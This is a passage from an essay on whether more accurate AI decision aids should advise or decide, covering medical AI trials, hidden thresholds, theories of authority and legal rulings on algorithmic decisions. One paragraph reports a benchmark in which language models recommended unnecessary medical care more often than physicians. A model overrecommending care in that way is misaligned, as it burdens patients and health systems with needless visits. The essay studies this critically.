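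Experts' ratings of a treatment plan are a proxy too, since what matters is whether the patient gets better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. Clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, worked with or without advice from a large language model. Expert reviewers were more likely to approve the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers who had the advice, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the group with the advice and 2.0 percent in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the advice, but not significantly. Treatment rarely failed in either group, so the trial had little room to show an improvement. Still,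 a hospital that had seen only the ratings would have expected a larger benefit to patients.

### When the system leads on only part of the question

In *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems*, Parsons, a doctor, describes two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. Each can have surgery or radiation now, with a risk of incontinence and changes to his sex life, or have regular tests and treat the tumour only if it grows. A study of more than 82,000 men found that fewer than 3 in 100 died of such a cancer within 15 years whichever they chose, although the cancer was about twice as likely to spread in those who waited. Marcus is otherwise healthy and can't bear to leave a known cancer alone, so he chooses treatment. Tomás chooses regular tests because he has advanced heart failure, a more immediate danger than the tumour, and has seen what radiation did to a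 friend.

A system that read biopsies better than any pathologist would give the same output for both men. To advise Tomás, someone also has to know about hearts and about Tomás. Ballantyne called this a hybridised question, and the best source on one part of it is not necessarily the best source on the whole.

A source that predicts accurately may not even decide better than one that is mediocre at every part of the decision. Suppose a patient has a 30 percent chance of having a disease. A system estimates this exactly, while his clinician guesses 45 percent. But she knows him well enough to judge that treatment is worthwhile for him above a probability of about 20 percent, and the system assumes a typical patient's threshold of 50 percent. She treats him, which is right because 30 percent is above his threshold, and the system recommends against it.

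It makes sense for her to take the 30 percent from the system and the 20 percent from the patient, which she can do only if the system gives her a probability and not just a recommendation. This gap is narrower for a language model than for an image classifier, because the same model may hold a good deal of information about both hearts and tumours, though it would still need to be told that Marcus can't stand waiting.

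### Value judgments inside the output

A system that outputs only "malignant" or "harmless" has a built-in threshold, because someone chose how suspicious a mole must be to count as malignant. Suppose a clinic runs 1,000 moles, 50 of them melanomas, through the same classifier at two different thresholds.

| Cut-off | Melanomas flagged (of 50) | Harmless moles flagged (of 950) | Correct verdicts |
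|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 48 | 200 | 79.8% |
| High | 35 | 20 | 96.5% |

By the usual measure, the high cut-off is far more accurate. It avoids 180 needless biopsies but misses 13 more cancers, so about 14 biopsies are avoided for each additional cancer missed. Most patients would probably rather have the 14 biopsies than miss the cancer. A vendor who advertises 96.5 percent accuracy has made the opposite choice without saying so.

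Inductive risk is the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgments, because how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave others to act on them. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and argued that reporting a probability of 30 percent means accepting that 30 percent is the right figure, which also takes a judgment about whether the evidence is good enough.

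Jeffrey's suggestion is good practical advice for a decision aid, whatever its philosophical merits, because a well-calibrated percentage reflects much less of the designer's view about which errors are worse than a verdict does. The suggestion is harder to apply to a chatbot that writes a treatment plan in prose, with dozens of choices about what is worth doing and no percentages.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a benchmark, compares language models with physicians on three yes-or-no questions: whether patients could look after themselves at home, whether they needed an in-person visit, and whether they needed medical resources. On the original cases, most models were about as accurate as the clinicians. But most models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and this tendency often grew when the researchers altered superficial details of the cases. The models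 may have overestimated the danger, or they may in effect have had a lower threshold for recommending care. A patient who reads "see a doctor today" can't tell which, and the two call for different corrections.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on questions that general practitioners had sent to specialists. Following a system's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37 percent for doing nothing. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, where the system left out something the patient needed.

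The two results are compatible, partly because the researchers counted different things as errors. *Sense and Sensitivity* counts needless care as an error. Wu and colleagues told their expert raters to consider only medical harm to the patient and ignore the cost to the health system, so a wasteful test might not count as an error. So the scoring partly determines whether a model seems too cautious or too careless. Wu and colleagues admit that their harm ratings are subjective and come mainly from specialists at academic hospitals. A system tuned to do well on that benchmark would reflect those specialists' view of which mistakes matter, and patients would have no way to see that.

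### Asking for the patient's values, or learning them

McDougall's *Computer knows best?* (2019) uses the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that generated treatment recommendations for cancer patients. McDougall argues that if the value judgments in such a system are fixed and hidden, medicine could return to the paternalism it spent decades trying to leave, with a computer in the doctor's old role. A patient and doctor who use a recommendation with a hidden threshold are in a similar but milder position to people whose adviser has different goals from theirs.

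Ezio Di Nucci objects that McDougall confuses giving evidence-based advice with making the decision. Watson only advised, and the doctor and patient were free to choose something else. *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) revisits the exchange. The objection works when people know that the advice contains a value judgment. A patient who thinks a recommendation of surgery follows from the data alone has no particular reason to ask whether she minds the side effects more than the system assumed.

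McDougall calls for "value-flexible" AI that responds to the individual patient's aims, and thinks it could make patients reflect on their values more explicitly than they do now. The threshold formula shows roughly how this could work. The system would ask the pianist how much extra risk of the complication she would accept to avoid a one-in-a-hundred chance of numb fingers, which a busy doctor may never ask. It would then work out her threshold and tell her which side of it she falls on.

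People often haven't made up their minds about outcomes they have never experienced, and their answers can depend on the wording of the question. The aid's designer also has to decide which outcomes to ask about. If nobody thought to include numb fingers, a patient who cares most about avoiding them will get a personal recommendation that doesn't take them into account.

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) built an agent for advance care planning, in which people say what care they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Fifteen participants, all over 40, told the agent their preferences and then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to having only weeks to live while relatives disagreed. In each, the question was whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart, and participants agreed with the agent's choices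 86.7 percent of the time. The researchers cite evidence that human proxies get a patient's wishes wrong in about a third of cases.

The comparison favors the agent because its users had just told it what they wanted, whereas a daughter in a hospital corridor may be relying on a conversation from six years ago. Even an agent that knew nothing about a participant might have agreed with them fairly often, since many people would want resuscitation after a treatable infection and refuse it with weeks to live. A better test would measure how well the agent did on people with unusual wishes, but 15 participants are too few for that. However, six of the 15 had nobody they would trust to decide for them. For them, the alternative could be a stranger, and it would be much easier for an agent to improve on a stranger's decisions.

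Participants disagreed about what the agent should do. Some saw it as a way to think through their wishes, others as a way to defend those wishes in a family dispute, and others as a proxy whose decisions a human would have to approve. The researchers favour something in between, an advocate that learns a person's preferences over years and speaks for them in planning conversations.

### Are machines worse at treatment than at diagnosis?

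Parsons accepts that AI now rivals doctors at diagnosis but argues that doctors are still better at weighing treatment options, which researchers call management reasoning. Stanford's *Study suggests physicians make better decisions with help of AI chatbots* (2025) describes a trial that used five management cases. Ethan Goh, one of the trial's leaders, compares diagnosis to finding a destination on a map and management to choosing the route. In the trial, a chatbot working alone did better than doctors who had only the internet and medical references.

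Newer models have a much larger lead on the same cases. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave the cases to OpenAI's o1-preview, and two physicians scored its answers against a marking scheme that 25 experts had helped to develop. The model's median score was 89 percent. The doctors in the earlier trial had scored 34 percent with conventional resources and 41 percent with help from GPT-4, an older model. On six separate diagnostic cases, o1-preview scored 97 percent and doctors with conventional resources scored 74 percent. The model's lead over doctors with conventional resources was therefore about 55 points in management and 23 in diagnosis, whereas Parsons's argument would suggest a larger lead in diagnosis.

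Five cases is a small sample, but other studies suggest the same. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models and found them weakest at listing the possible diagnoses, and stronger at both the final diagnosis and management. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) tested a product called Doctorina and four general models on about 150 primary care cases. The systems scored between 62.9 and 86.6 for initial treatment, and the physicians scored 61.2. An earlier benchmark from China, *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (2025), found models worse than doctors at treatment decisions and at handling patients with several illnesses, but the models it tested are now old.

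Doctors compared better with AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, in a study with real patients than in one with actors. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE before an urgent care appointment. Evaluators who didn't know who had written each management plan rated AMIE's and the clinicians' plans as similarly appropriate and safe, but judged the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective. The clinicians had more information, because they had met the patients and could read AMIE's conversations with them. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), a small pilot with actors and automated scoring, AMIE scored higher than primary care physicians on taking a history and examining the patient by video. The physicians scored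 slightly higher on treatment plans (67.5 percent to 62.5), but that gap is small enough to be due to chance.

Practicality depends on things no textbook contains, such as whether the patient can get to the clinic on Tuesday. A system could learn some of that if someone connected it to the right records. A harder problem is that tests can award points only where experts agree on an answer. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), which found AMIE's plans at least as good as primary care physicians' in simulated consultations, notes that two doctors with the same patient and information may reasonably decide differently. A marking scheme can check whether a doctor offered both Marcus and Tomás the option of waiting, but not whether the doctor knew which of them would take it. The evidence therefore puts AI ahead on the shared part of treatment decisions, which is larger than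 many doctors suppose, but there is almost no evidence about the personal part.

### Could someone simply know more about values?

Marcus is normally the best source on what he wants, and whether he has a right to choose badly is a separate question. But some value judgments in medicine aren't about anyone's preferences. If two patients need the last intensive care bed, the doctor has to work out who should have it, and she can get that wrong. Perhaps some people or systems are better at such questions than she is. If so, the argument from superior knowledge could apply to ethics too.

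Moral deference means believing that something is right or wrong because someone else believes it. The philosopher Sarah McGrath, in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), asks why this seems so odd when we defer about almost everything else. Few of us would think less of a man who believed a mushroom was poisonous because an expert had told him, but we would wonder about him if he believed slavery was wrong only for that reason. If there are moral facts, some people are presumably better than others at finding them, and it should be sensible to ask those people.

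One explanation, which McGrath has also explored, is that we can't tell who the moral experts are. We can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather, but a disputed moral question has no independent result to check an answer against. A novice therefore can't rely on a track record, which Goldman thought was her best hope of identifying an expert.

In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch accepts that moral deference seems fishy but defends it by appealing to moral risk. When my choice could wrong other people, he argues, I should want to reduce that risk. If I have good reason to think that a friend judges such matters more reliably than I do, following the friend reduces it, so I should do that, other things being equal. Suppose a doctor makes 20 hard bed allocations a year and gets 14 right, while a colleague would get 17 right. If the doctor relies on her own judgment,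 three more patients a year will suffer an injustice, and it would be strange to tell them that she had wanted to think it through for herself.

Alison Hills gives the main argument on the other side in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Her example is Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat, realises that it raises moral questions, and asks a friend instead of thinking about it. The friend tells her that it is wrong, and Eleanor believes it. Hills is willing to suppose that Eleanor now knows that eating meat is wrong, but says she lacks moral understanding, which means grasping why it is wrong and being able to explain the reasons and apply them to a new case. Hills thinks this matters because we have to be able to justify ourselves to others, and because acting well includes acting for the right reasons. She does not object to moral advice that Eleanor uses to work the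 question out.

Enoch can accept all of this and still say that the doctor's understanding matters less than giving the bed to the patient who should have it. That seems right for a decision she has to make tonight. But the patient who doesn't get the bed, or his family, can fairly ask why, and "my colleague thought so" is a poor answer. The doctor also needs to understand the reasons so that she can handle the next case when her colleague is away. Hills's argument is therefore stronger against deferring as a regular practice than against deferring once, under pressure, to someone who is clearly better.

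The main question is whether anyone is clearly better. Enoch gives the example of a friend whose view of his country's wars has repeatedly seemed to him, in hindsight, sounder than Enoch's own first reaction. This gives the friend a track record of sorts, but it is only as reliable as Enoch's later judgment, which years of talking to the friend may have shaped.

A machine's record in ethics would be even harder to establish. Testers can measure how often a system's moral verdicts match a panel's, but a perfect match would show only that the system agreed with the panel, which is no reason to follow it when the panel is divided.

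Consistency is easier to check than justice. A tired doctor may give a hospital bed to one patient in March and refuse one to another in April whose case is the same in every respect she thinks relevant. Software that showed her the March case in April could prevent that without adding anything to her understanding of justice.

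## Does better judgment give anyone a right to decide?

A doctor who takes a wiser colleague's advice about the last intensive care bed still allocates the bed herself. Suppose that the colleague, or a machine, judged both the facts and the values better than she does, and claimed the right to decide. Estlund would reply that knowing better doesn't give anyone authority over others. The best argument against him comes from Joseph Raz, who thought that authority is justified by the service it does for the people under it.

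### Authority as a service

Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, roughly, is that it can help people do what they already had good reason to do. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out the parts of the theory, which look like this when applied to the mole clinic:

| Part of the theory | What it requires | In the clinic |
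|---|---|---|
| Dependence thesis | Authorities should base their directives mainly on reasons that already apply to the people they direct | The recommendation reflects the patient's health and not the clinic's revenue |
| Normal justification thesis | People would probably follow the reasons that apply to them better by treating the directives as binding than by working things out themselves | The clinician makes better decisions about moles by following the system than by judging each one |
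| Independence condition | Getting the matter right is more important than deciding it oneself | Little is lost if she doesn't read the photograph herself |
| Preemption thesis | The directive replaces the reasons it was meant to take into account | She doesn't count the regular border again |
| Knowability condition | People can find out that the authority meets these conditions | She can look up how the system did in tests |

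The preemption thesis is the one that Zagzebski adapted to belief. Raz compares a directive to a court's judgment, after which the parties can't argue the same case again. He says a directive gives people an "exclusionary reason", or a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In Placani's example, a yacht club's board bans inflatable slides from the marina. A member who thinks slides are fun shouldn't weigh the fun against the ban, because the board was supposed to have done that already. She can still act on reasons the board was never meant to consider, such as needing a slide to reach a drowning swimmer.

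Under this theory, authority varies from person to person. Raz's example is a pharmacologist, who may know enough about a drug's safety that the law on that drug has no authority over her, though she should obey laws on subjects she knows less about.

Raz's theory nearly supplies the premise missing from the argument that a better guide should decide, but a diagnostic system probably could not have authority in his sense. He says that authorities impose duties by expressing an intention to do so. A classifier that prints "malignant" expresses no such intention, though a hospital director who orders staff to follow it does.

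Quigley's *Against Deference to Authority* (2023) gives another reason for doubt. A law can meet Raz's test because the people who wrote it know more, or because it coordinates everyone, as when it tells them which side of the road to drive on. Quigley argues that a state needs both, since one that knew more but coordinated no one would be only a theoretical authority, a good source of beliefs. A mole classifier has nothing to coordinate, but a program that assigns operating theatres gives each surgeon a reason to keep to its timetable because the others are keeping to it, even if she could have drawn up a better one. A mediocre scheduling program may therefore have a better claim to obedience than an excellent diagnostic one.

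The independence condition rules out some very capable guides. Someone who plays every move a chess engine suggests will win more games, but they will have given up playing the game themselves. A person might reasonably object to handing over the choice of a career or a husband for the same reason. Raz doesn't treat every choice this way, and few people would insist on interpreting their own blood tests.

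### Whether people can tell that an authority is legitimate

Raz thinks that if people couldn't form reliable beliefs about who has authority, they would obey the right party only by luck. Placani doubts that they can form such beliefs. One of her objections distinguishes believing something from accepting it, which means acting as if it were true. You may believe that a tall ladder is stable and still not accept this until you have checked, because a fall would be so bad. Placani argues that the normal justification thesis gives people a reason to accept that someone has authority over them, but not a reason to believe it. Raz could answer that, on his theory, someone normally does have authority over you if you do better to obey them on a matter you don't need to decide yourself. A reason to believe that these conditions hold would then normally be a reason to believe that the person has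 authority.

Placani's other objections are harder to answer. The independence condition requires people to compare the value of being right with the value of deciding for themselves, which may sometimes be impossible. Marcus might get a slightly better result if a system chose his cancer treatment, but he might care a great deal about choosing it himself. Raz concedes that in such cases it may be undetermined whether a person is subject to the authority.

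She also complains that Raz never fully explains the "right reason" that authorities are supposed to help people follow. If people disagree about what counts as a good outcome, they can't check whether obedience has improved their results. This is a minor problem when judging moles, because a laboratory can test which ones were malignant, but a serious one when allocating intensive care beds, where the only available test of a system may be whether it agrees with a panel.

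Under the theory, people also have to keep checking whether an authority improves their decisions, but they aren't supposed to act on the reasons that would show whether it does. These requirements seem incompatible, but with a decision aid, different people can meet them. A hospital's statisticians can compare the system's conclusions with laboratory results every few months, and the clinician can rely on their findings without reopening each case. If a vendor's study misleads the statisticians, then on Placani's account the staff have an excuse for having obeyed the system, but it never had legitimate authority over them.

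### Why an infallible adviser creates no duty

Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*, argues that even when Raz's test is met, people usually have no reason to give up their own judgment. If your doctor tells you to eat more vegetables, you can give her advice great weight and still make the final decision. If this brings all the benefits of obeying her, it is the better choice because you also keep your autonomy. Himma thinks patients with cancer or AIDS are right to check their doctors' advice against the latest research, since a generalist can't keep up with every field.

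Himma allows exceptions. It may be sensible to treat advice as binding if the adviser is infallible and sincere, if you are hopeless at judging your own interests, or if the adviser knows so much more than you that second-guessing would be dangerous. He thinks such cases are not the rule, but admits that how often people can competently second-guess an authority is an empirical question. Machines with a large lead in accuracy make the exceptions more common. A clinician can also lose most of the benefit of a good system by overruling it a little too often, judging by the earlier figures on overrides.

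His argument about the right to rule doesn't depend on any of this. Imagine an adviser who always knows what morality requires and always tells you to do it. You ought to do everything the adviser says, but only because each thing was already your duty, so the adviser's instructions add no obligation.

Suppose a diagnostic system never makes a mistake. When it reports melanoma, the clinician ought to offer the patient treatment, and she would be reckless to ignore the report. But she owes this duty to the patient, and she has it because the patient has cancer. Similarly, people ought to leave a building when a reliable smoke alarm goes off, but nobody thinks they owe it to the alarm to leave.

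Raz's defenders can point to coordination, where a directive changes what people should do. Before the state tells people to drive on the right, nobody has a duty to do so. Himma replies that someone who then drives on the left does wrong by endangering the drivers who follow the rule, not by disobeying whoever issued it.

He thinks a party has a right to enforce its directives only if people owe it obedience. If a 16-year-old steals from a neighbour, she has wronged the neighbour, but normally only her parents may punish her, because she owes them obedience. A patient who refuses to have a melanoma removed may be making a terrible mistake, but he doesn't owe obedience to the system that found it, so the system's accuracy gives the clinic no right to operate on him.

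### Reasonable doubts about who knows best

Estlund's objection is partly about who has to accept the claim to know better. In Cato Unbound (2006), he considers giving more political power to economists or college graduates. Education may well improve people's judgment, but something else about graduates, perhaps a shared bias, might outweigh the improvement. Estlund doesn't claim that it does, but he says that a reasonable citizen could suspect it, and that her suspicion is enough to prevent the graduates' knowledge from justifying their rule over her.

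In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), the economist Bryan Caplan replies that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that Estlund's test, which requires a claim to expertise to be generally acceptable, comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. Caplan is right that a majority needs a justification too. Estlund accepts that majorities boss people, and in later work he argues that defenders of democracy probably have to show that it makes reasonably good decisions. So he thinks a legitimate procedure needs competence, and denies only that competence is enough.

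How far his objection applies to a machine depends on the kind of judgment the machine makes. It would be hard to reasonably doubt a classifier whose results laboratory tests have confirmed thousands of times. But reasonable people could easily doubt that a program can identify which prisoners deserve parole, since they disagree about what prisoners deserve.

A post on Bleeding Heart Libertarians divides the argument for rule by the knowledgeable into three claims: there are truths about what we should do politically, some citizens know them better than others, and this knowledge justifies giving those citizens power over the rest. Estlund accepts the first two claims and rejects the third.

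The philosopher Jason Brennan, whose reply Caplan praises in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, argues that even if knowledge doesn't entitle anyone to power, ignorance or incompetence can be a reason to deny someone power over others. We accept this for drivers and surgeons. If a clinician misses far more melanomas than the available software does, her patients might have a good case for taking the decision away from her, regardless of who decides instead. But someone has to define incompetence. If anyone worse than the best machine counts as incompetent, every improvement in software disqualifies more people and could eventually leave nobody competent to decide. A fixed minimum avoids this, but it lets a doctor who meets it keep her role even though a machine would do better.

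*Estlund on Epistocracy* offers a different reason to resist rule by the knowledgeable. The procedure for choosing may affect which options are available, so a poor chooser with good options can do better than an excellent chooser with bad ones. For example, some patients might agree to an operation proposed by a doctor they trust but refuse it if a machine proposed it, so the doctor would have an option that the machine doesn't.

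Estlund thinks authority doesn't always need actual consent. In one of his examples, a flight attendant orders passengers to help the injured after a plane crash. He argues that a passenger would be wrong to refuse her authority, and that a wrongful refusal doesn't release him from the duty to obey. A program directing people out of a burning building might be the closest a machine could come to this. It could detect which stairs were clear and prevent a crush by sending people different ways. But everyone's duty to comply would come from the emergency and the danger to other people, and most decision aids work in much calmer conditions.

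### Habits of compliance

Quigley accepts Raz's view that authority is justified when following it helps people act on their reasons, but denies that people should therefore set those reasons aside when deciding what to do. Suppose a government bans travel between districts during a pandemic. You live next to a boundary, and an ill relative who needs help lives a few streets away on the other side. You aren't an expert on epidemics, but you know something about your own case that the people who drew the boundary couldn't have known. Quigley calls this "accidental expertise", and no one can list in advance the subjects on which they will have it.

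Raz says we may disobey an order we can see is wrong without going through all the reasons, but should obey when finding the mistake would take expertise. Quigley thinks many bad orders fall between these cases. His example is the advice from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention early in 2020, which recommended masks for medical staff but not for most of the public. This made little sense to many people with no medical training. Someone who notices a problem like this has to think about the order itself to find out whether it deserves obedience, and exclusionary reasons were supposed to make that unnecessary.

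He proposes a habit of obedience instead. A habit works automatically in ordinary cases, but something surprising can interrupt it, after which every reason counts again. Most people, for example, drive to work without thinking about the route unless they see roadworks ahead. To allow for their own bias, people might disobey only when they are, say, more than 75 percent confident that the order is wrong.

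A clinician could treat a decision aid in the same way. If it labels two photographs of one mole, taken a minute apart, "harmless" and "malignant", she doesn't need to be a dermatologist to see that something is wrong. Under limited preemption, she would look for facts that the system lacked, while with a habit she can also respond to signs that nobody listed beforehand.

As with the rare moles, stopping to judge for herself helps only when the warning signs occur in cases where she does better than the system.

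Quigley admits that habits can also become too entrenched. A system that has been right for months readily produces such habits, and experiments are needed to test whether its users would still notice a surprise.

### Handing over your own choice and imposing a choice on others

If a patient, Marcus, asks a system to choose between surgery and radiation for him, his consent makes it acceptable to follow the system's choice, and we don't need a theory of authority to justify that. He can change his mind before treatment begins.

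Better judgment may not be enough when an institution imposes a system's choices on people who never asked for them. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, give the example of a friend who spends impulsively. You care about her, have an excellent record as an investor and would manage her money much better than she does, but none of this entitles you to take over her finances. Stone and Mittelstadt separate the question of who may hold power from how it is used and what it is used for. They treat accuracy, fairness and efficiency as matters of how power is used, so a system could have all three and its operator could still lack the right to use it.

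Some philosophers, Raz among them, think power can be legitimate because it achieves the right ends better than the alternatives would. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that this doesn't answer the complaint your friend would have if you moved her savings without asking. They accept that illegitimate power can sometimes be justified anyway. It was right to enforce the law against murder in apartheid South Africa, though the regime had no right to rule. So someone who thinks only outcomes matter and someone who cares about legitimacy could both approve of an imposed system that saves many lives, but they would still disagree about whether the people subject to it were owed a say.

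People can give institutions power over them by consenting, but Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that consent can do much to justify the power of high-stakes systems. Many people don't know that a system is judging them, and those who do may not understand it. Often they also have no reasonable alternative, as when every lender in a market uses similar software. Poorer people usually have fewer alternatives, so they would be the most likely to be subject to systems they never validly consented to.

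Stone and Mittelstadt also consider whether operators could justify their systems by reasons that every reasonable citizen would accept, but they think such reasons are too general to settle designers' choices. For example, reasonable people will disagree about how many harmless defendants a court may detain to prevent one crime. Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, which gives citizens equal influence over the rules, though they don't claim it makes the results fairer. They also don't think every system needs new permission. A company with a legal right to choose whom it hires may not need more authority to use software, unless the software changes that power or gives some of it to someone else.

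A common objection to Raz's theory, which he discusses, is that political authority requires a special bond between rulers and the people they rule, perhaps through consent or membership of a community. Citizens have some such bond with their own government, but it is hard to see what bond they have with a software company whose product their government has bought.

### Explanations owed to the governed

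In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar argues that people in power must be able to explain their decisions to the community that authorises them, as well as to the individuals affected. His main premise is that reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether officials have a right to their power and are using it properly. Suppose a town secretly chooses 1,000 residents at random to enforce its litter laws and keeps no record of their names. If one of them orders you to pick up some litter, you can't tell whether the town chose her. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give her any authority.

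Officials should be able to show which rules a system applies, what evidence it uses, whether it treats similar people alike, and whether a trivial change in the input would reverse the result, though he doesn't ask for an account of every calculation. They also need an audit trail from a decision back through each person who authorised it.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why the rule matters even when the data are correct. It used income averaging to look for benefit overpayments. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, nothing in the second, and claimed benefits only while out of work. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, their income is $1,000 a fortnight, so they wrongly appear to have been earning while claiming benefits, even though the annual figure is correct. Lazar says that explaining the decisions revealed a rule that the system should not have applied.

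Citizens can check a rule like that without any expertise in computing, but they can't check a neural network whose workings its own designers don't understand. Lazar compares a community that relies on such a network to a person who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. He thinks such a person determines the course of her own life less than someone who understands her choices.

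The comparison with a horoscope is weaker for a well-tested system, since a horoscope that had proved right in 10,000 checked cases would be a good reason to act. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, but patients could still find out who had tested it. A public record of the mole classifier's tests and of who chose its threshold probably meets most of Lazar's requirement. Explanations matter more for decisions about loans or welfare, because a person who knows why an official refused her can correct a mistake, change what she does, or argue that the reason was unfair.

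### Who gains power when a machine decides

A clinic may let a system book biopsies without asking a clinician, but the system can't claim or waive a right, and it isn't accountable to anyone. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) treats power exercised through software as a relation between people, including those who run the company and those who design or deploy the product. Lazar adds that generative AI may eventually complicate this picture. For now, his account is a reason to examine the roles of the clinic and the manufacturer.

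A manufacturer can gain power through a decision aid, as happened with COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate how likely defendants are to commit further crimes. Stone and Mittelstadt say it gave its maker, Northpointe, influence over detention that had belonged to the state. Lazar points out that Northpointe's chief executive could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to use one definition of fairness instead of another. Previously, nobody could do that without going through legislatures or courts.

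A diagnostic system's cut-off can have a similar effect, giving its manufacturer more influence over how cautious the profession is than any single clinician has ever had. In the earlier example, a high cut-off missed 13 more melanomas in every 1,000 moles than a low one and avoided 180 needless biopsies. If 100 clinics each used the same product to examine 1,000 moles a year, switching them all from the low cut-off to the high one would lead to 1,300 more missed melanomas and 18,000 fewer needless biopsies a year.

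Hospitals can take back some of this power. If a hospital sets the threshold after hearing from patients, and the manufacturer can't change it without permission, the choice belongs to an institution that already has some right to make it. A hospital that accepts the default setting has also made a choice, although its managers may not know what that setting is.

### How the law gives expert views weight without control

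Courts have long had to decide how to treat the opinions of people who know more than judges. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), workers at a Texas meatpacking plant sued for overtime pay for nights they had spent on call for fire alarms. The official who administered the federal wage law had published views on when waiting counts as work. The US Supreme Court held that such views don't bind judges, but deserve weight according to how thorough, well reasoned and consistent they are. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that these qualities give a view "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". This approach is close to what Himma recommends.

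From 1984, under the *Chevron* decision, American courts went further and accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law that it administered. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that judges must use independent judgment about what a law means, though they may still learn from an agency's view, as in *Skidmore*.

Chief Justice John Roberts based the argument partly on competence, writing that courts are better than agencies at resolving ambiguous laws. But the majority also relied on a 1946 statute that tells courts to decide questions of law. Congress can still pass a law that lets an agency decide a subject within set limits. It may do so because of what the agency knows, but the agency's power comes from that law.

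In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court applied a similar distinction to software. A trial court had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that using the score was unfair because COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, kept its method secret, so he couldn't challenge the result. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the scores. They may consider a score, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender could safely be supervised in the community. The court also required reports containing scores to warn judges, among other things, that the method is secret and that some studies have raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders.

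Nobody can see how much a score influenced a judge. A judge can sincerely report that it was one factor among many when the decision would have been different without it. The warnings call for caution but don't specify how much to discount the score. Loomis still couldn't examine how Northpointe had calculated his score.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that predicts whether people will repay their debts. EU data protection law generally gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions such as explicit consent. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bank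 could say that it didn't know how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did know, could say that it hadn't made the decision.

A clinician who signs off on a system's verdicts may approve most of them without rubber-stamping, since two good judges will often agree. But on the earlier figures, a system and a clinician who judge independently should agree on only about 74 moles in 100. If she approves 99 of its verdicts in 100, she is almost certainly relying on it heavily, even if the form records the decision as hers.

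In a 2025 case about the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held that people subject to automated decisions can ask for an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that handing over a formula isn't enough. This explanation is owed to the individual, whereas the explanations Lazar discusses are owed mainly to the public.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This category includes many systems used for credit scoring, hiring and medical diagnosis. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own information should have prompted doubt), and disregard, override or stop the system. The article protects a clinician's power to refuse, but she can still follow the system every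 time, and the power is of little use if she never refuses when she should.

The Act as passed in 2024 would have applied these rules from 2 August 2026 to uses on a list, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to postpone those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date would probably apply to the mole classifier.

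## What happens when people weigh advice from more accurate machines

A clinician who can override a system, a patient weighing a doctor's advice and a judge weighing an agency's view all have to tell good advice from bad, even when it contradicts what they already think. Psychologists have tested this ability by showing people a machine's answer and counting how often they switch to it when it is right and when it is wrong.

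### Advice that contradicts your own answer

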